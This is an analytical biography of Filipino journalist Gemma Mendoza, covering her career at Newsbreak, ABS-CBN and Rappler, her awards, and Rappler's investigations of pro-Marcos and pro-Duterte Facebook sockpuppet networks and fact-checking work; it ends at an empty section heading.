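# Gemma Mendoza: career and disinformation research at Rappler

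## Her career according to staff pages and conference biographies

Gemma B. Mendoza is a Filipino journalist who was on the team that started Rappler, a Philippine online news organisation, and has led its work on disinformation. She has also published as Gemma B. Bagayaua, the byline on her older stories, and as Gemma Bagayaua-Mendoza. Rappler began in 2011 as the Facebook page MovePH and opened its website in January 2012. Its chief executive, Maria Ressa, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Mendoza and several colleagues came to Rappler from Newsbreak, an investigative magazine that started in 2001, later moved online and then became part of Rappler. Disinformation is false or misleading content that people spread on purpose, unlike misinformation, which they spread without that intent.

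The fullest account of her career is Rappler's *About Gemma B. Mendoza*, an undated staff page. Shorter biographies from conference organisers overlap heavily with it. *Gemma Mendoza*, a speaker page from the World Association of News Publishers (WAN-IFRA), shares a whole passage with the staff page about her "multi-pronged efforts to address disinformation in digital media". Biographies from two other events repeat the summary of her reporting (governance and corruption, the security sector, disasters and other social issues) almost word for word. Speakers or their employers usually supply such texts, so the four biographies are closer to one source than to four. Journalism prize records are a better outside check because they give bylines, story titles and publication dates.

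### From the Senate to Newsbreak

Mendoza earned a bachelor's degree in history from the University of the Philippines Diliman in 1994, then worked at the Philippine Senate for five years. Rappler's page doesn't list her job there or the exact dates, but five years fits between her degree and 2000, when she began reporting for the magazine *Critical Mass* and its sister publication *CyberDyaryo*.

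In January 2001 she joined Newsbreak as a researcher and writer. The magazine's first issue came out on the 24th of that month. Three years later, while still at Newsbreak, she took a crash course at Stockholm University in Sweden on online publishing and research for Asian journalists. According to the staff page, her interest in the web and data began with that course. In 2006 she became Newsbreak's online editor and handled its move from print to digital.

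### ABS-CBN and the start of Rappler

In 2008 the broadcaster ABS-CBN partnered with Newsbreak. Mendoza became deputy editor for systems and research, and later editor-in-chief of ABS-CBNNews.com. According to Rappler, she had a key part there in planning "convergence", which meant getting the broadcast units to work with the online and social media operation.

The staff page gives no dates for her time as editor-in-chief, but a colleague's biography narrows it down. Isagani de Castro Jr., later Rappler's senior desk editor, ran the same website for 11 years. Rappler's *About Isagani de Castro Jr* places one of those years in the period when Newsbreak's company, Public Trust Media Group, managed the site for ABS-CBN. If his 11 years were consecutive, that year must have been the last of the Newsbreak period, and Mendoza was editor-in-chief before then.

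A notice from the autumn of 2010 also suggests this. *CMFR's Chronicles*, a news column of the Center for Media Freedom and Responsibility, a Philippine press freedom group, lists Mendoza as Newsbreak's online editor and doesn't mention the ABS-CBN post. She was most likely editor-in-chief for part of the period between 2008 and 2010. This is an inference, because CMFR was relaying an announcement by Newsbreak, which had its own reasons to use her Newsbreak title, and she may have held both posts at once.

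Rappler's founders left ABS-CBN within a few months of each other. Ressa was the network's vice president for news and current affairs until she resigned in October 2010, which CMFR's *Chronicles Archives* also cover. Glenda Gloria, a co-founder of Newsbreak, was chief operating officer of the ABS-CBN News Channel until January 2011. According to Rappler's *About Glenda M. Gloria*, she co-founded Rappler in July 2011. In its account of its ownership, Rappler says its first funding came from Ressa, the journalists who had founded Newsbreak, and investors from two Philippine companies, Hatchd and Dolphin Fire. Representatives of these groups formed the founding board in 2012.

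Rappler thus gained Newsbreak's people and their money as well as its name. According to POINT Talks, a conference series that hosted Mendoza in 2021, Newsbreak became part of Rappler in 2011. Gloria's biography gives the timing of the merger only as "later on".

Mendoza helped launch MovePH in 2011. WAN-IFRA says she also helped set up Rappler's "tech systems" but doesn't specify which ones. According to both biographies, she also started projects that connect journalism and data with citizen action, particularly around elections and disasters. MovePH, which by 2018 was the name of Rappler's civic engagement team, had a similar purpose.

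Sources differ on whether Mendoza was a founder of Rappler. Her staff page describes her as "one of Rappler's pioneers", WAN-IFRA describes her as "one of Rappler's founding team", and some published lists of Rappler's founders include her name. The distinction looks deliberate, or at least consistent, on Rappler's own site, where Gloria "co-founded" the company and Mendoza was a pioneer. Rappler's account of the funding doesn't settle the question, because it refers to the Newsbreak founders as a group, and Mendoza had joined that magazine as a staff researcher and writer. "Founding team" is the safest description because the biographies support the early membership and operational work it implies, and it leaves open whether she put in money or sat on the board. The founding date also varies. *WEBINAR*, a page of the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), says a group of journalists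 founded Rappler in 2012, which is the year of the website and not of the Facebook page.

### Job titles at Rappler

Her earliest Rappler title is probably "head of research and strategy", which appears in the International Journalism Festival's *Gemma Mendoza*, an undated speaker page for the annual festival in Perugia, Italy. The biography refers to a 2011 book as Newsbreak's "latest" and does not mention disinformation, the main subject of every later description of her job. Both details suggest that it dates from Rappler's first years. Festivals do reuse old biographies, however, so it is weak evidence of when she spoke there or how long she kept the title.

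By April 2021 she was head of digital strategy. POINT Talks used that title for a session on 21 April 2021 and described the job as leading Rappler's research and related initiatives on disinformation. WAN-IFRA's undated page, which gives the broadest account of her work, lists her as both head of digital strategy and data privacy officer, the person responsible for how an organisation handles personal information. According to the page, she led the development of Rappler's content, data and partnerships, as well as "risk management on tech platforms", which presumably refers to the hazards of depending on companies such as Facebook to reach readers. She also worked on disinformation through fact-checking, research on large data sets, and workshops with communities.

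By November 2023 her title had changed again. OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), a page posted on 29 November about an event where recipients of an OpenAI grant presented their projects, lists her as "Head, Digital Services and Lead Researcher for Disinformation and Platforms". This is the first of her titles to mention disinformation. The same list has Don Kevin Hapal as Rappler's head of data, so by then someone else led at least part of the data work. The list gives titles without duties, so it is hard to tell whether "digital services" was a new job or a new name for digital strategy.

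Her exact title in 2025 and 2026 is unconfirmed. Rappler's staff page has no date or job title, only the statement that she leads the organisation's efforts against disinformation.

### *The Enemy Within*

In 2011, the year of MovePH, Newsbreak published *The Enemy Within: An Inside Story on Military Corruption*, which Mendoza wrote with Gloria and Aries Rufo, a Newsbreak reporter who has since died. Her biographies describe its subject as military corruption and civilian neglect, so by their account the book also covered civilians' failure to deal with what was going on in the armed forces.

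The three had worked at the same magazine for years. All of them appear in The Philippine Star's *PCIJ wins top prizes in 16th Jaime Ongpin Awards* (2005), which reported on prizes for stories from 2004. Gloria had co-written "Cover-up in the military" in November 2004. In December she published "A comptroller's hidden wealth" (a comptroller controls an organisation's spending). Mendoza was one of five colleagues who contributed reports to that story. Rufo was a finalist with two other stories. The magazine's staff had therefore covered corruption and the security sector well before the book.

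### Awards, personal and shared

Mendoza's biographies mention "recognition" from several award-givers without giving years, titles or placings. The award-givers' own records are more exact and show somewhat lesser honors than the biographies suggest.

Mendoza's best-documented awards are from the Jaime V. Ongpin Awards for Excellence in Journalism, which CMFR has run since 1990 in memory of a finance secretary under Corazon Aquino who had campaigned for press freedom. In the 2005 round, she was an individual finalist in the investigative category for "Reclaiming land, Tony Leviste-style", which Newsbreak published on 15 March 2004. She was one of six finalists outside the top three, who each received a plaque and 10,000 pesos. She also shared in that year's third prize, which The Philippine Star reported went to Newsbreak for two articles, "A comptroller's hidden wealth" and "The godfather".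 Gloria was the lead author of the first, to which Mendoza contributed reporting, and the sole author of the second.

She was a finalist again in 2006 for "Guns and gold", which ran in three issues of Newsbreak between 5 December 2005 and 30 January 2006. CMFR had just begun to judge daily newspapers separately from other publications, and its *JVOAEJ names finalists; will announce winners on June 29* lists her story among six finalists in the investigative category for non-dailies. Three of the six won prizes, but hers did not, according to CMFR's *Inquirer, BusinessMirror, and PCIJ win JVOAEJ top prizes*. Another Newsbreak reporter, Miriam Grace Go, won second prize for "Cheats Inc." Being an individual finalist two years in a row is a good result for a reporter at a small magazine, but the staff page's statement that her stories "have won awards and recognition" might suggest more.

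In 2010, Mendoza was a finalist for the Developing Asia Journalism Awards, which the Asian Development Bank Institute in Tokyo gave for reporting on development. The judges looked mainly at how well a story connected issues such as urbanisation or the environment to poverty. Her article, "Flooding in Metro: Who is to blame?", appeared on the Newsbreak and ABS-CBN sites on 2 October 2009, days after typhoon Ondoy had flooded Metro Manila. She argued that climate change and poor governance had made the storm's effects worse in a city already prone to floods. CMFR reported that she and another Newsbreak finalist, Purple Romero, would go to Tokyo for a forum from 17 to 19 November 2010.

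That record identifies Mendoza only as a finalist. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism's *Laiban Dam story finalist in ADB journalism award* (2010) reported a second runner-up prize for the center's fellow Roel Landingin, who had written about the secretive tender for a 52-billion-peso dam. The competition had several categories, so his result does not determine hers.

The third award in her conference biographies is the hardest to verify. WAN-IFRA and the Perugia festival both cite the UNICEF-Philippine Press Institute Awards for Child-friendly Journalists, but neither gives a year or a story, and the biographies are the only evidence of Mendoza's award. The Freeman's *TF's Kidstuff bags UNICEF-PPI outstanding kids' newspaper/section award* (2007) confirms that the awards existed and reports on their sixth round, which honoured newspapers as well as individual journalists.

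The Data Journalism Awards, an international competition run by an association of senior editors called the Global Editors Network, went to Rappler rather than to Mendoza herself. Her staff page says the competition recognised "data journalism projects she led" but does not identify them. Two projects on record could fit that description. One is #SaferRoadsPH, which combined visualised data on road crashes with MovePH's coverage. In May 2018 the network named it data journalism website of the year, from a shortlist of 99 nominations drawn from 630 entries. Rappler (2018) reported that its data story on road deaths in Cagayan Valley, presented at a safety forum, led local police to draw a pedestrian crossing in chalk outside a school. A reader then offered to pay for paint, and the local government later painted permanent crossings at major schools.

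A year later the network shortlisted a portfolio by Rappler's data team in the category for large newsrooms. According to Rappler (2019), the portfolio collected stories on social media, disinformation and democracy that drew on data from fact checks. One examined the pages that Facebook had taken down in 2018, and another a Russian disinformation system and its influence on Philippine social media. This is Mendoza's field, so the staff page probably refers to this portfolio. But both were team honours. Rappler credited the road safety coverage to MovePH, and Ressa, who accepted the 2018 prize in Lisbon, spoke of a partnership between journalists, a road safety organisation and volunteers.

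Mendoza's biographies list no fellowships, though Rappler lists them for other staff. Gloria's page, for example, includes a British Chevening scholarship and a Nieman fellowship at Harvard. The only professional training on Mendoza's staff page is the 2004 course in Stockholm.

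## Investigations of propaganda networks on Facebook

The most detailed account of how Mendoza investigates is a case study she wrote with Vernise Tantuco, a member of Rappler's research team, for the Verification Handbook, a manual for journalists. *How investigating a set of Facebook accounts revealed a coordinated effort* explains how a tip about 26 Facebook accounts led to a database covering tens of thousands of pages. Her biography there still lists her as head of research and strategy, so she probably kept that title until at least August 2019, the latest date in the text.

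An investment analyst who found the accounts suspicious provided the tip in the autumn of 2016. That May, Filipinos had elected Rodrigo Duterte president, and Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos Jr. had narrowly lost the vice-presidential race to Leni Robredo. Marcos is the son of the dictator Ferdinand Marcos, who declared martial law in 1972 and was ousted in a popular uprising in 1986. The 26 accounts consistently denied the well-documented abuses of martial law and attacked the younger Marcos's rivals.

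### Checking the 26 accounts

The team began by logging each profile's personal details, the pages it followed and other information in spreadsheets, then checked what they could. An account under the name Mutya Bautista listed her job as "software analyst" at ABS-CBN, but the company told Rappler that she did not work there. Using reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online, the team found that her profile photo was of Im Yoona, a Korean pop singer. Many of the other accounts also used photos of celebrities, and one used a picture from a pornographic site.

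Many real people use a singer's photo or claim a better job than they have, so these checks weren't enough on their own. The team also noticed that the 26 accounts had more groups than friends. Filipinos tend to have many Facebook friends because they use the site to keep in touch with relatives abroad, but each of these accounts had fewer than 50. Bautista had 17 friends and belonged to more than 100 groups, including Marcos campaign groups, communities of Filipinos overseas, and buy-and-sell groups. Together, the groups had over 2.3 million members.

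That total is an upper limit on how many group members the account could reach directly, and the number who read its posts was certainly much lower. It counts someone who belonged to five of the groups five times. It also includes people who had stopped using Facebook, people whose feeds never showed them the posts, and any fake accounts like Bautista's. To get near the limit, the account would have had to post the same item in every group. The 100 groups averaged about 23,000 members, so a link posted in three average groups could reach at most 69,000 people, before any of these deductions. Reshares could carry a post further, but membership totals don't measure them.

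In a study of the 2019 elections, Rappler gave a higher figure of about 2.9 million members, as of 6 October 2016, for groups connected to one fake account. It doesn't name the account. The account may be a different one, or the team may have counted Bautista's groups on another date.

The earliest profile photos and posts suggested that the 26 accounts dated from the last quarter of 2015, a few months before the election. After the vote, Bautista shared a false story about an earlier marriage of Robredo's in a pro-Marcos group. Another of the accounts posted the same story in a different pro-Marcos group on the same day, with a caption that matched hers down to the punctuation. Tantuco and Bagayaua-Mendoza concluded that the accounts were sockpuppets, invented identities used to promote a point of view. Their conclusion is convincing because the signs are of different kinds, and an innocent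 explanation for one, such as a fan's choice of photo, doesn't explain the others.

### Who ran them

The accounts kept promoting the same websites, including OKD2.com, Ask Philippines and why0why.com. OKD2.com published hoaxes and other material that favoured the Marcoses and Duterte. Its current registration record is private, but a record from July 2015 gave a person's name that matched one of the 26 accounts. Another account in that name interacted with some of the sockpuppets. The team also found the same ID for Google AdSense, an advertising service, in the source code of all three sites. Each AdSense account has a unique ID.

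Tantuco and Bagayaua-Mendoza are right to call this person only the "potential" puppet master. A shared advertising ID is good evidence that one person or business collected the income from the three sites. It is weaker evidence about who operated the Facebook accounts, because anyone can share a link, and people can register a domain or open an account in someone else's name. Since the sites carried advertising, the owner may also have published pro-Marcos stories for commercial reasons, because they attracted clicks. By September 2016, Facebook users had shared content from OKD2.com 11,900 times. Tantuco and Bagayaua-Mendoza attribute some of those shares to the sockpuppets but can't determine how many. Facebook eventually removed the 26 accounts, along with connected pages and groups.

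Rappler first reported on the accounts in an October 2016 series. Ressa wrote the opening part, published on 3 October, and Chay F. Hofileña wrote "Fake accounts, manufactured reality on social media", published on 9 October. In another part, on Facebook's algorithms, Rappler argued that fake accounts and anonymous pages gained reach by attaching themselves to real people. Its main example was Mocha Uson, an entertainer turned pro-Duterte blogger whose page had more than 4 million followers. Mendoza later described the method in a case study with Tantuco. They write as "we" throughout, so the case study doesn't show how much of the checking she did herself.

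### The Sharktank

The manual work took weeks, and Rappler then built a database called the Sharktank to automate the collection of posts from public Facebook pages and groups. According to Rappler, the database began with the groups connected to the 26 accounts. When members of those groups shared posts from other pages and groups, the team added the ones that carried political content or hoaxes. It found others through readers' tips to Rappler's fact-checkers or Facebook's own fact-checking tool. For each addition, software copied the public posts as far back as it could, so the researchers could study old posts as well as new ones.

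The Sharktank database covered over 16,000 pages and about a thousand groups when Rappler described the method in its 2019 election study, and roughly 40,000 pages by August 2019. Rappler's *Patient Zero* (2022), a study of how Filipinos get information online, gives totals for July 2021 of 68,097 pages, 23,736 groups and about 383 million posts. These figures measure how much Rappler was monitoring, not the number of propaganda pages. The Sharktank also follows news organisations, government agencies, charities and brands, and before the 2019 elections Rappler added candidates' pages and meme pages that sometimes shared political posts.

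The Sharktank could also collect as many as 10,000 different links a day from the posts. Fact-checkers' data suggested that at least 500 of the linked websites could be hoax sites. Many appeared to be disposable, because their domains were recently registered and links to them appeared on Facebook only briefly.

The database covers only public material, so it excludes private groups and messages. Facebook personalises each user's feed, so even a complete copy of a page's posts would not show who saw them. Rappler built the collection by starting from groups that sockpuppets had joined and following shared posts outwards. This method is useful for finding connected pages but poorly suited to estimating how common they are across Facebook. When the team searched CrowdTangle, a monitoring tool that Facebook owned, they found more pages named after Senate candidates that had no direct link to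 the networks they already followed. Rappler accepts the limitation and doesn't present its data as representative of all Philippine content on Facebook.

### "Networked propaganda"

In November 2019 Mendoza used the Sharktank for a three-part series on the Marcos family. *In Dishonor of*, by the communication researchers Gaw and Bunquin (2024), lists her as the author of Part 1, dated 20 November, and Rappler lists her as the author of Part 2, dated 21 November. Part 3 followed on 22 November, also under her name. Tantuco is credited as a contributor to all three parts, and Akira Medina to Part 1.

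As of 5 September 2019, Rappler had found over 360 pages and over 280 groups that supported members of the Marcos family. The number of new pages per month began to climb in 2014. In July of that year, the dictator's widow, Imelda Marcos, hinted at her 85th birthday celebration that her son should run for president. The number rose again before the 2019 election, in which Imelda's daughter Imee won a Senate seat. The dates are approximate because Rappler counted a page as active from the first post the Sharktank found. Duterte had far more fan pages, around 1,800, most of which appeared after he took office.

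Part 2 is about the Marcos family's wealth. In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that Swiss deposits of about 658 million US dollars should go to the government because they were out of proportion to Ferdinand and Imelda Marcos's lawful income. In May 2014 a page called Pinoy Rap Radio nevertheless argued that no later president had been able to prove that Marcos stole billions. The post drew more than 331,000 shares, 38,000 comments and 369,000 reactions before Rappler checked it in November 2018. The page's administrators then deleted it without a correction. Other pages claimed that the fortune was a gift of up to a million tons of gold from a royal family called Tallano. Historians have found no proof that the Tallanos' kingdom existed.

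Rappler puts total engagement with the false claims in its list at over a million shares, reactions and comments. The Pinoy Rap Radio post drew about 738,000. If the total includes that post and is not far above a million, most of the measured engagement came from that one post, and the hundreds of other pages mattered less than their number suggests.

The claims in Part 3 fall into three groups: exaggerated achievements, attacks on the rival Aquino family, and denials of abuses. Many lists of achievements mixed real building projects with invented firsts, such as Asia's first airport. Others claimed that a dollar cost 1.50 to 2 pesos under Marcos. According to central bank data, it cost 3.91 pesos when he took office in 1965 and 20.46 when he fell. Rappler calls this a 423.46% depreciation, but that figure is the rise in the dollar's price; the peso lost about 81% of its dollar value. The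 attacks on the Aquinos included a claim that Benigno Aquino Jr., the opposition leader whose assassination helped bring Marcos down, was a Malaysian citizen. Some denials came from people close to the dictator, such as his defence minister Juan Ponce Enrile, who said in a 2018 conversation with Bongbong Marcos that there had been no massacres.

By the time of the series, Facebook had already removed some of the pages and accounts for "spammy content" or "coordinated inauthentic behavior", its term for accounts that work together to mislead people about who is behind them. In September 2020 it removed two larger networks, one from China and one from the Philippines. Rappler reported that the analytics firm Graphika found the Chinese network's attention to Imee Marcos "particularly striking". Facebook linked the Philippine network to military officials, and Rappler says its own investigation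 led to that takedown. Facebook can see login and device data that journalists can't, so its removals are useful outside evidence of deception. But they cover only some of the pages in Mendoza's series, and a ban for spam is weak evidence of political direction.

### An organised campaign or enthusiastic fans?

Part 1 of the series concludes that the pages, groups, websites and influencers "appear to be part of a systematic campaign" to improve the family's image and return it to power. This is harder to establish than the finding about the 26 accounts, which the team checked individually and for which it had several kinds of evidence. For the 640 or so pages and groups, the argument depends mainly on timing, repeated claims, and their promotion of each other's posts. The series doesn't report payments, instructions or insider testimony, and the Marcoses did not grant Rappler an interview.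 Mendoza also concedes in Part 3 that not all the false stories came from the family.

Shared content is consistent with a central plan, but supporters also copy each other without one. Rappler's later research found that when ABS-CBN lost its licence to broadcast in 2020, fans of its celebrities reported pro-government influencers en masse and at times drowned them out. Rappler noted that the fans' tactics resembled those of the pro-government pages, and attributed the success of both to volume and connectedness. The Marcoses' opponents could act together in a similar way. Gaw and Bunquin studied 18,067 tweets from September 2020 under a hashtag meaning "Day of Thieves", which users spread to protest a proposed holiday for the dictator. They describe the connections between these users as loose and ad hoc. They cite Mendoza's series as evidence of entrenched disinformation networks, but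 didn't retest her Facebook data.

Rappler's own numbers also give some reason to doubt that this was a tightly run operation. *Patient Zero* looked at around 3,000 pages and groups with "Marcos" or "Duterte" in their names and found about 300,000 posts over seven years. That is an average of 100 posts each, or roughly one a month, so many of the pages and groups must have been close to dormant. Fewer than 2% of the posts contained the words "martial law", which suggests that rewriting the history of martial law was a small part of what they did. However, a keyword count misses videos and text inside images, which are common formats for propaganda.

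Other journalists independently found similar material. CMFR's *Against Rewriting History* praised a Philippine Daily Inquirer series by Mariejo Ramos, who monitored about 100 pro-Marcos pages and groups with over six million followers combined. Her findings support Mendoza's description of the content but don't establish who organised it. As with Bautista's groups, the follower total counts people more than once if they follow several pages or groups.

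Interviews with the people who do this work are better evidence of organisation. In 2018, the media scholars Jonathan Corpus Ong and Jason Vincent Cabañes published research based on 20 in-depth interviews and access to fake accounts whose operators had shared their passwords. They found a hierarchy with advertising and public relations strategists at the top, anonymous influencers with 50,000 to 2 million followers below them, and poorly paid operators of fake accounts at the bottom. *Politics and Profit in the Fake News Factory* (Ong and Cabañes, 2019) distinguishes four work models of political trolling. An operator told ABS-CBN News for *Unmasking the trolls* that his group counted it as a success when newspapers, radio or television repeated its message.

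These interviews make an organised Marcos campaign more plausible, since they show that politicians could buy such services. But the researchers kept their informants anonymous and the informants hid the financing, so nobody can match the interviews to the pages in the Sharktank. The findings also show that searching for identical captions catches operators who paste a shared script but misses those who rewrite it well. According to a summary by the fact-checking organisation VERA Files, workers received a common script and used their own creativity to turn it into posts that would spread.

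The strongest evidence for real enthusiasm concerns Duterte. Political scientists analysed more than 20 million posts, comments and reactions on the official Facebook pages of the five main presidential candidates in 2016, and later surveyed 621 people online. Duterte barely posted and wrote about himself in the third person, yet his page had the most engagement. Grace Poe posted at least three times as often and answered her supporters, but her page was the least popular. Duterte's voters had also decided earlier than other candidates' voters and were the most likely to attend rallies. The researchers concluded that his online following at least partly reflected grassroots support, though they accepted that paid trolls and influencers had boosted it.

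That study covered official pages, where the sockpuppets in Mendoza's case study were not mainly active, and its survey took place in August 2017, by which time people may have misremembered how they decided. It also contains little about the Marcoses. Still, it is a good reason to doubt explanations of Philippine elections that depend on fake accounts alone. The Marcos network is most likely a mixture, in unknown proportions, of some paid or deceptive operators, some people earning advertising money, and many sincere supporters who repeated what they saw.

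Mendoza's claims about the effect on voters go further than her evidence. In Part 2, she says the strategy seems to be working because Bongbong Marcos almost won in 2016, and in Part 3 she makes the same argument from Imee's victory in 2019. She doesn't compare voters who saw the material with voters who didn't in either part. *Patient Zero* came somewhat closer to measuring the effect, using online focus groups of 10 people in each of six areas. Most participants who had seen the false claims knew they were dubious, but some appeared to believe them, and participants' political views seemed to make a difference. The focus groups don't show whether the claims changed anyone's politics or mainly appealed to people who already agreed.

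### Work without Graph Search and CrowdTangle

Repeating the 2016 investigation would be harder now. Facebook's Graph Search let the team look up a user's public posts across groups, so a reporter could spot the same caption in two places. Facebook closed that function in 2019, and researchers have since had to enter each group to search it. Meta, Facebook's parent company, shut down CrowdTangle in August 2024. Image searches, calls to employers, domain records and advertising IDs don't depend on Facebook's tools, so those parts of the method still work in 2026, although site owners can hide their registration details.

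Cristina Chi, a reporter at Philstar.com, had to work this way after police arrested Duterte on an International Criminal Court warrant on 11 March 2025. GIJN's *How a Filipino Reporter Exposed Disinformation Networks Defending an Ex-President* describes how she found at least 200 accounts and pages with identical messages that called the arrest a kidnapping. She searched Facebook for only the first few sentences of the message, because longer searches tended to fail and would have missed small variations. A browser extension collected the results but often lost the links, so she spent four or five days entering posts in a spreadsheet by hand and taking screenshots in case their owners deleted them. She stopped at 200 because the work was too tiring, and the real number may be much higher.

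Chi thought that 10 or 20 matching posts would not have been enough for a story. Many of the accounts looked real, and some added "CTTO" ("credits to the owner"), which Filipinos use when reposting someone else's words. So she opened each account and checked its photos, friends and earlier posts, much as Rappler's team had done with the 26 accounts nine years earlier.

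## Talks, fact-checking and published commentary

Rappler began fact-checking around 2016, the year it received the tip about the 26 accounts. According to the Philippine Institute for Development Studies (PIDS), a state think tank, Mendoza said in a PIDS webinar that Rappler started when it "saw the rise of disinformation in cyberspace". She has since discussed the subject with researchers, students and other fact-checkers.

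### Where she has spoken

Her earliest dated talk was on 21 April 2021, in a POINT Talks session titled "Fact-checking community: Where we are and what tomorrow brings?" On 27 August 2021 she spoke over Zoom to students from several universities, in a webinar that MovePH ran with a student arts and communication society. The PIDS webinar was part of the sixth biennial meeting of a network of more than 50 research institutions. It took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the exact date is unconfirmed. The dates and subjects of her appearances for WAN-IFRA and at the International Journalism Festival in Perugia are also unconfirmed. OpenAI listed her among the participants in its 2023 event for grant recipients.

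Mendoza's latest known appearance was on 24 November 2025, when she was one of the panelists responding to the main speaker at the 24th Jaime V. Ongpin Annual Memorial Lecture at the Ateneo Professional Schools. Rappler's *24th Jaime V. Ongpin lecture focuses on fighting disinformation* (2025) gives her essentially the same job title as OpenAI did in 2023.

### How Rappler checks claims

In the PIDS webinar, Mendoza said Rappler had stepped up its fact-checking because of false health claims. It worked with the CoronaVirus Fact Check Alliance, a global group of fact-checkers that had checked almost 10,000 claims about COVID-19 and the response to it. PIDS doesn't report how many of those checks were Rappler's.

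She also said fact-checkers need to get their results to the public. Rappler made videos in Taglish, the everyday mixture of Tagalog and English, taught its methods in webinars, and ran Facebook groups for people who wanted to help.

Her reported talks contain little about how Rappler chooses or tests claims. At the student webinar, two of her colleagues gave the practical advice, according to the student newspaper Atenews (2021). Tantuco told students to focus on the claim and not attack the person who made it. Pauline Macaraeg, another Rappler researcher, recommended reverse image search, web archives, geolocation tools and InVID, a program for verifying videos. She told students to look for primary sources such as eyewitnesses, scrutinise the source a post cites, and find corroborating evidence.

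Some of the claims come from readers, who can email suspicious posts to the fact-checkers. Others come through Facebook, which has two outside fact-checking partners in the Philippines, Rappler and VERA Files. Sister (2025) writes in *Interdisciplinary Efforts and Strategies to Counter Disinformation*, the proceedings of a University of the Philippines roundtable, that both have signed up to the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN). Mendoza has written that the network's code requires newsrooms to disclose their owners, funding and methods.

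At the roundtable, Ellen Tordesillas of VERA Files listed her organisation's criteria for choosing statements to check. A statement must be factual and relevant to social or political issues, and the team must be able to check it within 24 to 48 hours. VERA Files also considers how far the statement has spread, because a check can give a false claim more publicity. Rappler's criteria may differ, but it doesn't limit itself to recent claims. It checked the Pinoy Rap Radio post about the Marcos fortune more than four years after it appeared.

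Tordesillas also gave an example of the limits of fact-checking. VERA Files had checked Bongbong Marcos's claim to be an Oxford graduate, but people who saw the correction did not focus on his dishonesty. This is one fact-checker's impression rather than a measured result, but it fits the finding in *Patient Zero* that participants' politics seemed to affect which claims they believed.

### Kinds of false content

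At the student webinar, Mendoza spoke about the different types of misinformation and disinformation. Atenews reports her examples but not her definitions. She was most concerned about false claims that target particular people, such as Leila de Lima, then a senator, and Sarah Elago, a party-list representative. She said hateful posts about activists were "creating an environment that is justifying violence". Atenews doesn't report any evidence she gave for a link between posts and attacks, and such a link would be hard to establish.

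She also worried about false information in emergencies, when people need verified information to prepare, respond and recover. This concern connects her disinformation work to her earlier reporting on disasters.

To explain why repetition matters, she quoted a line about repeating a lie until people accept it as truth and attributed it to the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels. The attribution is common but doubtful, since nobody has found the line in his speeches or writings.

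### What she asks of the public, schools and platforms

Mendoza gave almost the same advice in both webinars. She said people should go directly to credible sources, learn to recognise dubious claims, check what they share, report abuse and "call out platforms for inaction and abuse". She also told the PIDS audience that disinformation was a complex problem that required collaboration.

Mendoza's advice to students was about their own habits. Her only published demand about education is in a 2023 Rappler article, where she argued that an institute that trains journalists should teach them courage, because a newsroom that exposes wrongdoing can lose advertisers and be attacked by troll armies.

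By November 2025 her demands of the platforms were more specific, and at the Ongpin lecture she talked about technology companies' responsibility to label fake content. She said that synthetic material, especially realistic deepfake video, had drowned out real content in social media feeds. She argued that companies profited from this, citing a Reuters investigation, based on internal Meta documents, which found that Meta charged suspected fraudsters higher advertising rates. The finding is good evidence that Meta earned money from advertisers it suspected of fraud, but it only partly supports her point about deepfakes, because many fraudulent ads don't use them and people also post many deepfakes outside advertising.

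She welcomed innovation but said that "platforms should not be allowed to profit from content theft". She warned that they would otherwise destroy the market in information, art and culture that AI depends on. This complaint is separate from the one about deepfakes, since labelling a video as synthetic can warn viewers but doesn't compensate anyone whose work a company has used.

Another panelist, Dominic Ligot of the Philippine AI Business Association, preferred to detect the coordinated spread of falsehoods and limit the reach of those responsible, without policing what people say. His proposal is closer to Mendoza's investigations than labelling is, because they identified networks by their behaviour. Labels wouldn't have helped much against the 26 accounts, which used ordinary photos and text.

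Mendoza's position on new laws against disinformation is less clear. In July 2026 Rappler signed a joint statement by Philippine media groups, Bulatlat's *Getting the solution right* (2026), supporting measures that build resilience to disinformation and preserve democratic freedoms. Rappler signed as an organisation, so the statement doesn't establish her own view.

### Fact-checking in 2025 and 2026

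Rappler published 545 fact-checks in 2025, according to its year-end review, *Engineered lies* (2025). Deepfakes accounted for 6.61% of them, or about 36. They typically advertised "miracle cures" for chronic diseases, using synthetic voices and altered video to make doctors appear to endorse the product. Another 5.32% of the fact-checks dealt with fake relief aid, class suspensions and calamity information, which often came with links to sites that steal personal data.

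Many more of the checks were about politics. The Duterte family was the subject of 155 checks, or 28.44% of the total, and 109 of these were about the former president. After his arrest in March, false stories spread about his health, release and death. Checks related to President Marcos made up 11.93%.

The deepfake share isn't comparable to Mendoza's warning about social media feeds, although it looks low beside it. Fact-checkers choose claims that they consider important and can test, rather than a random sample of what people see. A feed could be full of synthetic videos that make no checkable claim. Because the selection isn't random, Rappler's count is also weak support for its conclusion that falsehoods in favour of the Dutertes were the most common kind.

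In *AI fakery rises but cheapfakes still rule the race*, Gonzales and Chua (2025) reported a much higher share of deepfakes during the 2025 election campaign. Members of Tsek.ph, a fact-checking coalition, identified 35 altered claims between 11 February and 10 May, 11 of which probably involved deepfake technology. The share is higher mainly because Gonzales and Chua counted only altered material, while Rappler's total includes every kind of false claim. Even in their count, simpler edits outnumbered deepfakes.

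In the same review, Rappler says the main problem used to be crude trolling but is now a "vast, organic network of real people" who believe the false claims they share. That would make it misinformation rather than disinformation. But Rappler also cites research by The Nerve, a data forensics company, which found that Duterte's supporters had coordinated their activity and paid for advertisements. Some cost less than 100 pesos and others as much as 8,999. As with the Marcos network, it is unknown how much of the activity is organised and how much is sincere.

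Rappler's fact-checking partnership with Facebook has become less secure since Meta withdrew from independent fact-checking in the United States in January 2025, though Meta said at the end of that year that it had no immediate plans to do so in the Philippines. The partnership is awkward for Rappler because Mendoza, its lead researcher, accuses platforms of profiting from deception, but it hasn't stopped her from criticising Meta.

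In an IFCN survey about 2025, 76% of 141 fact-checking organisations in 71 countries described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis, Rappler reported in *Fact-checkers had tighter budgets, but reached more people in 2025* (2026). Income from partnerships with Meta and TikTok fell, but 62% of the organisations said their audiences had grown, which the IFCN attributed partly to video. These results are global and don't cover Rappler's own finances specifically.

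### The dispute over trust in news brands

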